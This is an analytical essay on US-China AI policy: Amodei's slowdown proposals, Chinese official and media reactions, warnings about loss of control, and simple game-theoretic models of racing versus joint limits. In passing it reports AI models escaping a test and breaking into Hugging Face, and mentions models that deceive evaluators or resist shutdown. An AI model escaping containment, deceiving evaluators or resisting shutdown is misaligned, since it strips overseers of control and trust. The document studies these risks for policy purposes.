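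Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed to competition from cheap Chinese open-source models, which Anthropic has a commercial reason to hold back. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, argued that a company benefits when people believe its product will decide the fate of nations, because it becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its valuation and makes it harder for others to enter the market. Liu said talk of a China threat serves both American power and these companies' valuations, but also that people should take the long-term risks seriously.

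Two days later the Global Times published a broader accusation. In Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Chinese experts say that Americans who want to slow down and Americans who refuse to stop share the aim of containing China. This describes Amodei's essay quite well, since he wants both to slow frontier AI and to extend the American lead. It doesn't describe the whole slowdown camp, because MIRI would give China a veto over American training runs, and the campaign group Pause AI says it mainly wants an international pause under a treaty that China signs. The theory is also hard to disprove, because American racing and American restraint would both count as evidence for it.

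### Cooperation and containment at once

Xiang's charge depends on whether a country can seek a joint limit with a rival while restricting that rival's access to chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute posed the question from Beijing's point of view: if Washington wants help with frontier safety but restricts China's access to frontier compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

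The United States has done both before. It signed nuclear arms treaties with the Soviet Union in 1972 and 1987 while it and its allies kept up an embargo on advanced technology. But the two nuclear arsenals were roughly equal by then, and the embargo covered far more than the weapons the treaties limited. With AI, the chips Washington withholds are the ones an agreement would have to limit, and Amodei wants a wider gap between the United States and China.

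The severity of the conflict between the two aims depends on what the countries are trying to agree on. If they only agree to warn each other about accidents, both gain, regardless of who has more chips. But if they agreed to limit the pace of development so that both improved their models at the same rate, the American lead would stay as it was. If the chip restrictions also remained, Chinese developers would face a second limit that American ones did not. Beijing might still sign if it feared losing control of AI more than it wanted to catch up. Otherwise it would want something in return, most obviously chips. MIRI's draft treaty offers them, while Amodei wants to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls".

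The argument for pressure is that a country which expects to fall behind has a reason to settle early. Amodei told ChinaTalk in 2025 that China by then had one company near the frontier, and that whether it stayed there depended on how many chips it could get. If the restrictions convinced Beijing that it couldn't win a race, a joint limit might look attractive. Pressure hasn't stopped the two governments from talking. In the statement that accused Washington of seeking hegemony, the commerce ministry said that both presidents had agreed to official talks on AI and that China was willing to hold "constructive and professional discussions". This shows that containment and dialogue can coexist, but not that one caused the other. Washington had also agreed to sell China H200 chips during this period, and those sales could explain the talks just as easily.

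The restrictions also give Washington leverage only if it is prepared to loosen them. Beijing has a reason to make concessions if it thinks signing would lead to that. If Washington means to keep the restrictions whatever China does, they may weaken China but give it little reason to sign.

*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) gives the best evidence that containment destroys trust. On 13 September Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, published a blog post that went viral. Liu writes the low-level code that lets chips run models efficiently, and expects AI to do it just as well within a year. Liu keeps working anyway, reasoning that other companies would build the same systems if DeepSeek's staff held back. Amodei gave a similar argument in January for why democracies couldn't slow down.

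Liu added that Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Zhang calls the comparison abhorrent, but reports that readers overwhelmingly supported the post and that prominent Chinese media covered it sympathetically. Zhang concludes that the Chinese technologists who know the American AI community best are starting to see that community as driven only by hostility to China. Political analysts in Beijing search company balance sheets and opinion polls for signs of a coordinated plot, and often miss how sincere the American convictions are.

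This is a viral post and its comments, not a survey, and much of the anger is about closed models and a few companies' power, so it would remain even if Washington lifted every chip restriction. The anger still matters because a slowdown inside Chinese laboratories would need Chinese engineers to explain what they are training and perhaps to report colleagues who cheat, whereas customs officers can enforce a chip ban without their help. If those engineers think Americans invented the danger, they will give inspectors much less help.

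Bauschard warns, as critics of the chip controls and of Aschenbrenner's plan had, that a very large American lead could make China think it was running out of time to act militarily.

Xiang is wrong that the two aims contradict each other, but has good reason to be suspicious of the terms. As Amodei describes the plan, China would accept a limit on its development while the United States kept withholding chips. The effects version of the dominance claim fits this part of the plan well, though Amodei may be right that a Chinese lead would be dangerous.

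### Reactions in the United States

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, two of Amodei's main rivals, responded favourably within hours. Their support deserves some weight, because a general slowdown would make it harder for them to overtake Anthropic. But it was easy to give before anyone had set a limit, as Musk's signature on the 2023 pause letter had been.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed, and that month he dismissed the alarm as a sales tactic. Under Amodei's plan, slower development would reduce Nvidia's chip orders at home, and the export restrictions would close off China.

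Trump rejected the slowdown the day after the essay appeared. He said the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". He called people who warned about AI "very negative forces", though he also spoke of guardrails. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Leavy sided with Trump in a column titled *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026).

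These are the Americans best placed to pursue dominance, and they turned down the slowdown, which would be odd if it were a strategy for American dominance. But they could still adopt the other half of the plan, which concerns China. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, also wants America to stay ahead of China, and Amodei cites their agreement that a Chinese lead would be dangerous. If the government tightened chip controls and left American companies alone, it would be following Amodei's advice on China without giving developers the extra time he meant that advice to provide.

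Critics of the industry asked instead who should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. But Anthropic was winning that competition, had just finished two profitable quarters, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. In a companion newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share sale. Amodei compares the embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish banks, and that an evaluator from METR has no such power.

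This objection concerns company power and would apply equally if China had no AI industry. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya made it more crudely, accusing Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, criticizes the foreign policy instead, accusing Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War while denying it. Amodei had told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China".

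### The summit, the Accord and the second essay

Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States later that month, and AI governance was among the topics for his meeting with Trump. The White House then announced steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, less than three weeks after Beijing had threatened countermeasures over distillation. A hotline doesn't slow AI development, but the two countries can cooperate on one without equal access to chips.

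On 29 September Trump and company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The name is misleading because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, according to Arnold & Porter (2026) in *What's In A Name?*. In December Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. So a version of Amodei's first step spread to his competitors, and even to Nvidia. The commitments add checks on AI companies' work but set no limit on its speed, and they do nothing to reduce the American lead.

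In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a federal law that would go further. It would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace frontier development more generally. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies to be liable for harm they cause even if they obey the law. He reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators.

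Such a law would bind American developers even if China accepted no similar limit, so it is the most burdensome limit on the United States that Anthropic has supported. Amodei still calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

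Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, mostly supports the proposals but thinks that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and that its idea of good practice is "woefully inadequate". He also summarizes Amodei's reply to people who say that regulation would give China the lead. Amodei argues that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. To slow China, he backs the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills.

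The chip measures in Amodei's programme are closer to passing than the safety law, which he describes as "an early outline". Bills for the chip measures already exist, and in early December members of Congress were trying to add stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill. Congress could therefore restrict China well before it limits the speed of any American company.

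## Chinese official warnings about catastrophic AI risk

In September 2026 Chinese state media called Amodei's slowdown plan a Cold War script. Two months later Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published a warning that AI could threaten human survival. The warning counts against the view that Americans made up the danger to hold China back, since the Party has no reason to spread such a story. It counts much less against the view that existential-risk advocacy has the effect of promoting American dominance, because Chinese officials can believe in the danger and still think that American remedies mainly serve American power. Since 2023 they have often expressed both beliefs in the same documents.

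### What Chinese authorities have said

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a formal but nonbinding statement of the Chinese government's position, on 18 October 2023. In it, China asked countries to keep AI under human control at all times and to stop terrorists and criminals from misusing it. China also objected to exclusive groups, technological monopolies and unilateral measures that obstruct other countries' development of AI. The United States extended its chip controls to Nvidia's A800 and H800 that same month, so these objections were clearly aimed at it.

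Two weeks later, China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or through unintended problems of control. The Declaration is good evidence of common ground between Washington and Beijing, but it doesn't mention extinction, sets no limits on AI development and gives nobody the power to check what a country does.

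On 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi called for measures to prevent loss of control. No source in China has more authority than a speech by Xi. According to Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), he also said that AI should be a tool people can trust and must always remain under human control. He called on countries to oppose stretching the concept of "national security" in AI and putting one's own security above that of others.

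That month OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026), a commentary on Qiushi's website, compares the models to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room and searches the teacher's office for the answers. Zhong retells Nick Bostrom's story of a machine that is told to make paper clips and, without malice, uses up the planet to do it. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that people will lose control of AI completely, and Yann LeCun's view that such fears come from projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong concludes that a growing number of people see loss of control as a real risk, blames America's market-led approach for the incident, and rules out giving up AI development. The commentary shows how directly Chinese writers could discuss the subject in an official outlet, although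 a website commentary has little authority.

On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a long article in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the Chinese internet. It came out the day after Amodei's essay, but Chen can hardly have written it in reply overnight. Chen heads China's main civilian intelligence agency, so the article is good evidence of what worries the security services. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reprints his six risks:

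- Hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours and undermine the political system.
- AI makes it cheaper to find and exploit software flaws. Chen gives Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as examples.
- Foreign spies could use AI to collect secrets, and careless Chinese users could leak them by typing them into foreign AI products.
- Countries with a technological lead could use national security as a pretext for monopolising AI.
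- Opaque algorithms, tampered data and unclear liability could put strain on the law and on public trust.
- AI is changing how armies fight.

Loss of control isn't one of the six headings, and The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) notes that the article doesn't mention human extinction. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen wanted stricter security reviews, a platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning, and specific laws on AI research, development and use.

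On 3 November, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. The agency is powerful because it directs industrial policy, but this was only a plan to write standards. Its importance will depend on whether the standards cover the training of frontier models and whether companies must follow them.

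The Qiushi essay, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing, 2026), followed on 16 November under the name Qing Yuan. It first lists more familiar dangers, such as faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and military algorithms that misjudge a situation and escalate a conflict. It then describes a "more alarming" danger: frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and might even threaten human survival.

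*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in a Chinese outlet this authoritative. Qiushi belongs to the Party's Central Committee, so the essay was presumably reviewed carefully, but it isn't policy. It gives no orders to ministries or companies, and some readers may see it as the journal's own view. Some Chinese readers also take the key term, *zhineng baofa*, to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The passage is only two clauses in a long essay that doesn't call for slower development. Still, Qiushi's website repeated it word for word eleven days later in a shorter version of the essay, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so it was probably not an editor's oversight.

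The most authoritative Chinese statements are the vaguest. Xi talks about keeping AI under human control, but the explicit warning that losing control could end humanity came from a journal essay.

### Social stability, misuse and loss of control

Chen's first concern is that people will use AI against the Party. His ministry had similar priorities in 2023, when it listed data leaks, cyberattacks and data manipulation among the dangers of AI, as Cai reported in the South China Morning Post. American campaigners such as Yudkowsky worry mostly about losing control of AI.

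This contrast partly reflects who is speaking. A security minister's job is to look for enemies, and American security officials also write mainly about hacking, spying and weapons. When the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, it was reportedly concerned that foreign military intelligence might get them. Trump has called the fear of runaway AI a hoax, which goes further than anything in Chen's article. Comparing Trump with Zhong would be just as misleading, because it would suggest that China is the country that worries about losing control.

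Scientists' warnings are easier to compare than officials' because Chinese and Western scientists have issued some jointly. In April 2026 Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin met Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others at the Royal Society in London, the fifth meeting in a series the four started in 2023. Their joint statement, described in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), was about AI cyberattacks and biological misuse. They warned that within a year, groups with limited technical skill could acquire some of the cyberattack methods that only states have now. This group, which includes some of the Western scientists best known for warning about extinction risk, also chose to address misuse, probably because governments can act on it soon.

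The difference in emphasis leads to different rules. A government worried about rumours will filter and label what chatbots generate. Neither measure would have stopped OpenAI's models from breaking into Hugging Face. Zhong nearly makes this point, writing that even if every sentence an AI produces is safe, its actions taken together may not be, because it can combine thousands of small steps into a route its designers never imagined. Chen's monitoring platform might help with both problems if it tracked what AI agents do as well as what people post.

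### Concern, leadership or cheap talk

The best evidence that the concern is real is that the warning appeared in Qiushi, whose main readers are Party officials. A warning meant only to impress foreigners would more naturally appear in English. China is also promoting AI throughout its economy, public services and government under a programme called AI Plus, so a Party journal gains little at home by telling officials that the technology might get out of control.

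But not all Party publications share this view. In June 2026 Hongqi Wengao, a magazine published by Qiushi, carried an article by the scholar Yang Jianlei. Yang describes AI as a tool of production without a will of its own, and treats panic about machines replacing people as a confusion that could lead to strategic misjudgement (Hongqi Wengao's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026)). Five months later Qing wrote about AI with goals that people didn't intend. Either the official view changed in between, perhaps because of the incidents that summer, or there is no settled official view.

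Others may see the warnings as part of a bid to lead world governance of AI. A country that wants to write the rules has to show that it takes the dangers seriously, and these now include existential risk. In July 2026 China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, which Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026) describes as the first intergovernmental body devoted to AI. Its stated purpose is to help developing countries catch up. Qing cites World Bank figures that a few rich countries have 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital, which is an effective argument to make to other countries. That August, Chen Zhimin, a vice president of Fudan University, published *China's Threefold Path in Leading Global AI Governance* (2026) on the People's Daily theory page.

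This reading is probably right, but it doesn't show that the concern is fake. If the benefit to American companies is weak evidence of what Amodei believes, the benefit to Chinese diplomacy is equally weak evidence of what Qing believes.

A sceptic could say that China gives up nothing by issuing these warnings, and the proposed remedies give that view some support. The third part of Qiushi's essay, summarised on its website in *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026), calls for safety red lines and continued human control. But it also wants countries to choose their own form of regulation and to start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Those projects may build trust, but none of them would slow or inspect a model that was escaping human control. Qiushi's *全球人工智能治理体系存在哪些短板* (2026) also admits that countries endorse shared principles but fail to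 turn them into rules, and that a global technical standard can take years to negotiate. A plan that starts this way is far too slow if an intelligence explosion is a real possibility.

Qiushi blames the slow pace on export controls and exclusive clubs, which it says have destroyed the trust needed for joint risk assessment and limits on military AI. This explanation has some merit, as Chinese engineers' anger at Anthropic suggests. But it is also a convenient excuse, because Beijing can regulate its own companies without that trust.

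### What would show that Beijing means it

Strict rules for Chinese laboratories would be the clearest sign that Beijing takes its own warnings seriously, and it could impose them without any foreign agreement. China already has binding AI law. *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展* (Zou, 2026) describes an amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, with a new article that supports AI research and calls for risk monitoring and safety supervision. Network operators that neglect their security duties and cause especially grave harm face fines of up to 10 million yuan, or about $1.4 million. In September the Supreme People's Court told judges how to handle AI disputes, including cases where someone copies a person's face or voice without consent.

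These rules are stricter than American ones in some areas, but those Zou discusses mainly concern fraud, deepfakes and liability. To address the danger described in the Qiushi essay, a rule would have to require laboratories to test whether their models deceive evaluators or resist shutdown, and let officials stop training if a model does either. The power to stop training matters more than a $1.4 million fine, which would be a weak deterrent for a company that spends far more than that on one training run. The planning agency's promised standards could include such a rule.

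Open-weight models would be a harder test of these warnings. Chinese companies win customers by giving away their best models, and Xi encourages open source. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, proudly reports that Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities. Chen had named Mythos as a sign of a dangerous new stage in hacking. Now that GLM-5.3's weights are public, nobody can recall it. If Beijing made a company hold back a model like that until it passed safety tests, it would be giving up influence and sales for safety, which would be much stronger evidence of concern than another speech.

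Accepting inspection would be even stronger evidence that China's fear is sincere. MIRI's proposed treaty would put American inspectors in Chinese data centres, while Qiushi insists that each country has a sovereign right to regulate in its own way. Refusal wouldn't prove that the fear is false, since a government can fear AI and fear American spies more. China also has fewer chips, so it may suspect that inspections would mostly reveal its weaknesses. A more realistic early step would be to exchange the results of tests for dangerous abilities, or to report within days any incident like the one at Hugging Face.

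Trump and Xi agreed to official talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the Qiushi essay. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "joint guardrails", and Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, as jacquesthibs notes. The essay may have been meant to prepare officials for such an agreement, or the timing may be a coincidence.

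### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Much of the case for an American lead in AI assumes that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh traces this claim almost entirely to people and companies associated with the United States. In passages that Amadori and colleagues quote, he accepts as plausible that past some point the leader in AI could keep its advantage indefinitely. But he disputes the claim that China is already racing to reach that point and use it to gain lasting dominance.

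Rendall and colleagues agree that this is far from clear. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and find that China doesn't obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to beat America to superintelligence. The open-weight releases that Zhou Li lists, including Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, support their view. A government that expected a small lead to be decisive for the century would be unlikely to let its companies publish their best work. But open releases are also a sensible strategy for a country that is behind, because free models undercut the profits that pay for American research.

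In *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, Hyams (2026) adds an argument about China's capacity. Hyams, a former head of the job site Indeed who sits on the board of a political fund that supports AI safety rules, cites an estimate that Chinese companies own 5% of the world's AI computing power. He also argues that they advance largely by distilling American models, so they would probably slow down if American companies did. The 5% figure is weak evidence of what China wants, because the chip controls would keep it short of computing power even if it were racing as hard as it could. The distillation argument is stronger, although distillation explains only part of Chinese progress.

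The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Chinese officials. In David Cowhig's translation (2026), Chen calls AI "the main arena of global technological competition" and a new arena for rivalry among major powers. He wants to use the state's ability to mobilise resources nationwide, and quotes Xi on "seizing the initiative" in that competition. In April he had listed the technology contest between great powers among six kinds of threat to China, alongside terrorism and espionage (Trivium China's *China's spy chief lays out threat landscape* (2026)). In Hongqi Wengao, Yang asks how China can go from following to leading. Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion would therefore be wrong if it meant that only Americans describe AI as a contest.

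But these officials are mostly describing a different contest from a race to superintelligence. Chen wants self-reliance in chips and software, and emphasises practical applications. AI Plus is meant to spread AI through factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Yang wants China to avoid what he sees as the Western habit of simply adding more computing power and electricity. A country can pursue all of this without believing that a single AI system will decide the whole competition. On the public evidence, Beijing is competing hard for technological and economic leadership but has not committed to building superintelligence first. A secret programme could exist, although one on the necessary scale would be hard to hide for long.

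Chinese companies fit the American picture better than their government does. Alibaba's chief executive has made artificial general intelligence the company's primary objective, and Amadori and colleagues count Alibaba among the established companies pursuing superintelligence. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies now take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence, and warns that this could change quickly.

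That gap between company and state matters for policy because Aschenbrenner and Amodei have a weaker case for seeking a decisive American lead if Beijing has no plan to dominate the world with superintelligence. But a model that trains its own successors could get out of control as easily in a Beijing laboratory as in a San Francisco one, even if nobody in the Chinese government had asked for a race.

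## How fear of China and fear of any builder lead to different rules

Many people who fear losing control of AI still want the United States to build superintelligence first, while others who think the danger is just as great want everyone to stop. The two groups may disagree only about how bad a Chinese victory would be and whether anyone can enforce a limit on both countries.

### A small model

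Count a catastrophe, such as human extinction, as a loss of 1. Count a world that the rival dominates as a loss of *d*, a number between 0 (no loss at all) and 1 (as bad as the catastrophe). Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe, and *w* the chance that the rival comes to dominate if there is no catastrophe. A government's expected loss is then

*p* + (1 − *p*) · *w* · *d*

The first term is the danger from AI that nobody controls, whoever built it, and the second is the danger from a rival that controls its AI.

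The values in the table are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. They describe three policies as Washington might see them, with China as the rival.

| Policy | *p* | *w* | Expected loss | Loss if *d* = 0.1 | Loss if *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 + 0.08*d* | 0.208 | 0.240 |
| Unilateral slowdown | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 + 0.425*d* | 0.193 | 0.363 |
| Joint limit | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.09*d* | 0.109 | 0.145 |

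Racing is the most likely to cause catastrophe because developers in a hurry test less. An American slowdown makes catastrophe slightly less likely, but gives China an even chance of dominating. A joint limit slows both countries, so it reduces the risk further without helping China.

If no joint limit is available, the choice depends on *d*. Racing has the lower expected loss when *d* is above 0.05 ÷ 0.345, or about 0.145. So two people who agree on every probability in the table should still want different policies if one thinks Chinese dominance would be a tenth as bad as extinction and the other thinks it would be half as bad. The first should want the United States to slow down alone, and the second should want it to race.

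Racing would beat the joint limit only if *d* were above 10, meaning that Chinese dominance was more than ten times as bad as extinction. So people who fear China and people who fear any builder should back the same rule when a reliable joint limit is available, but may back opposite rules when it isn't.

Fear of China also matters less to someone who is nearly certain of catastrophe, because 1 − *p* is small. If the chance of catastrophe were 95% under racing and 90% under a unilateral slowdown, with the same values of *w* as before, the slowdown would be better at every *d*. That is roughly Yudkowsky's position.

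### What a refusal reveals

A person can prefer a race to a unilateral slowdown without wanting dominance. The formula includes no benefit to the United States from dominating anyone, and under it someone who only moderately dreads Chinese rule would still prefer to race.

Refusing a reliable joint limit is harder to explain, because on these numbers no amount of fear of China justifies it. Something else must make racing attractive, and a wish for American dominance is an obvious candidate. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a way to estimate how strong that wish would have to be, by comparing building superintelligence alone with a pause that both sides keep. If winning has value *W* and catastrophe does harm *D*, the pause is better whenever the chance of catastrophe is above *W* ÷ (*W* + *D*). For someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times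 as bad as winning is good, a 10% risk is enough. A person who puts the risk at 20% and still turns down a reliable pause must think winning is more than a quarter as good as catastrophe is bad.

But winning could bring medical cures and economic growth as well as dominance. One commenter on the post points out that fast progress might let an individual leader live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. Others may refuse a joint limit because they don't believe in the danger. If *p* is the same with or without the limit, they gain nothing from it, and even a small chance of Chinese cheating makes it worse than racing. Refusal is therefore evidence of a wish for dominance mainly in people who say the risk is high. It is much weaker evidence in the case of Trump, who called the risk a hoax.

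The argument also depends on the limit being reliable. With *d* at 0.5, the loss from a joint limit is 0.10 + 0.45*w*, so the limit is better than racing unless cheating raises *w* above about 0.31. With *d* at 1, that threshold falls to 0.20. The people who fear China most therefore need the strictest inspections, so asking for them is not a sign of bad faith.

Cheating would probably increase the risk of catastrophe as well. If China secretly ignored the agreement altogether, the United States would in effect have slowed down alone, and its loss at *d* = 0.5 would be 0.363 instead of 0.145. The joint limit would still be better than racing as long as the chance of this was below about 44%. Someone who rejects a limit because China might cheat should be able to describe inspections that would bring the chance low enough, and if no inspections would satisfy them, they probably object for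 some other reason.

### Where the published models disagree

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each decide whether to accelerate. Both accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. RAND published the study, and Open Philanthropy helped fund it. In the acknowledgements, Abraham, Kavner and Moon thank Jason Matheny, who had urged Congress to restrict China's access to chipmaking machines. So people close to the chip controls also supported work on when cooperation serves a country's own interest. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, also finds that adding shared existential risks to the race could create conditions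 for cooperation.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much two countries must fear losing control of AI before they would pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If the countries are level, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, the paper's formulas imply that each would keep to a mutual pause if losing control were more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Neither would pause while the other raced unless that ratio were above about 8.9. Between those two figures, both would rather stop together than race, but each needs assurance that the other has stopped. This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described.

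An American lead makes a mutual pause easier for the United States to keep and harder for China. If the lead gives the United States a 73% chance of winning, the same formulas put its threshold for keeping to the pause at 0.4 and China's at 2.8. This partly supports the lead-for-safety version of the dominance claim, since the country in front can stop more easily. But the bigger the lead, the more China has to fear AI before it will agree to stop too. Two of the study's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, so its assumptions deserve some scrutiny. The result is sensitive to the 15% figure, which is a judgement based on surveys of researchers.

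Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion for a race that is already under way. If China will build a dangerous system anyway, waiting doesn't protect the United States from the catastrophe. In the small model, a unilateral slowdown then leaves the chance of catastrophe, *p*, at 0.20, the same as racing. The expected loss is 0.20 + 0.40*d* for slowing down and 0.20 + 0.08*d* for racing, so racing is better at any *d* above zero. Making the catastrophe worse doesn't deter anyone, because it raises both losses equally. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which rational players deploy a system despite expecting a net loss, and argues that smaller disasters along the way would not stop them either.

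Tan disagrees with Roussel and colleagues mainly about whether one country's restraint makes the world safer. Roussel and colleagues think it does, because a careful country may still win and would then build a safe system. Tan assumes that the rival keeps accelerating and that the winner takes nearly everything. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers. If they are right, countries have less to gain by rushing. Tan's argument is strong against a unilateral slowdown but does not undermine a joint limit, because a joint limit would change what China does. It does suggest that shared fear alone won't produce such a limit. Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe systems and promising the loser a share of the winner's gains. That promise would make losing less frightening, which lowers *d* in the small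 model.

The small model also omits China's reaction to an American race. Because of the security dilemma, Beijing might respond by racing harder. If that raised *p* under racing to 0.25 and *w* to 0.20, *d* would have to be above 0.36, not 0.145, for the United States to prefer racing to slowing down alone. The model also leaves out any benefits from AI, so delay appears to have no downside. It treats the choice as a single decision, although governments could change course as they learned more. It also omits war, competition among American companies and misuse by terrorists.

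It also leaves out measures that reduce *p* without slowing anyone down. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share safety methods. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. But *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work by Jeffrey Ding which found that sharing the more complex nuclear safety technologies took close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing its secrets.

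### Who gains and who loses

The choice of rule also determines who bears the burden. The table compares American-style chip controls, testing rules that apply to companies in one country, and a limit on training that the United States and China both accept.

| | Chip controls | Domestic testing rules | Joint limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| American laboratories | Gain: weaker Chinese competitors and more chips | Lose a little money and possibly some time | Lose the chance to pull further ahead, but can keep selling existing models |
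| Chip makers | Lose Chinese customers | Little change | Lose orders for new training chips; may regain sales to China |
| Chinese laboratories | Lose the most | Gain a little time | Lose the freedom to catch up; may regain access to chips |
| Users of open-weight models | Get fewer and weaker Chinese models | May get fewer American ones | Keep today's models but wait longer for better ones |
| Countries with no frontier company | Lose data-centre business and depend more on Washington | Get better-tested models, perhaps later | Face less danger, but have little say and wait longer for benefits |

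American laboratories benefit most clearly from chip controls. Even the January 2026 relaxation of those controls protects them by putting American buyers first. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that officials now consider sales of chips like Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, but exporters must certify that there is enough supply in the United States.

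Export controls cost chip makers money, but the losses are easy to exaggerate. The Cairo Review puts the damage to Nvidia, AMD, ASML, Samsung, SK Hynix and others at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects it to reduce their research spending for years. It doesn't show how much of that damage the controls caused, and Nvidia can offer other customers the chips it can't sell to China. Finding other customers wouldn't help Nvidia under a joint limit, which reduces demand from everyone, so a joint limit would be an odd choice for someone who mainly wanted to help American industry.

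Chinese laboratories can't avoid the controls by moving abroad, because the controls apply to any company with a Chinese parent, according to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026). A joint limit would also stop these laboratories from training stronger models, but it would stop their American competitors too.

Domestic testing rules have the smallest effects of the three, and most of the burden falls on the companies that create the risk. But a strict testing rule would probably delay American open-weight models more than closed ones, because nobody can recall published weights. Users would then turn to Chinese models, which American tests don't cover.

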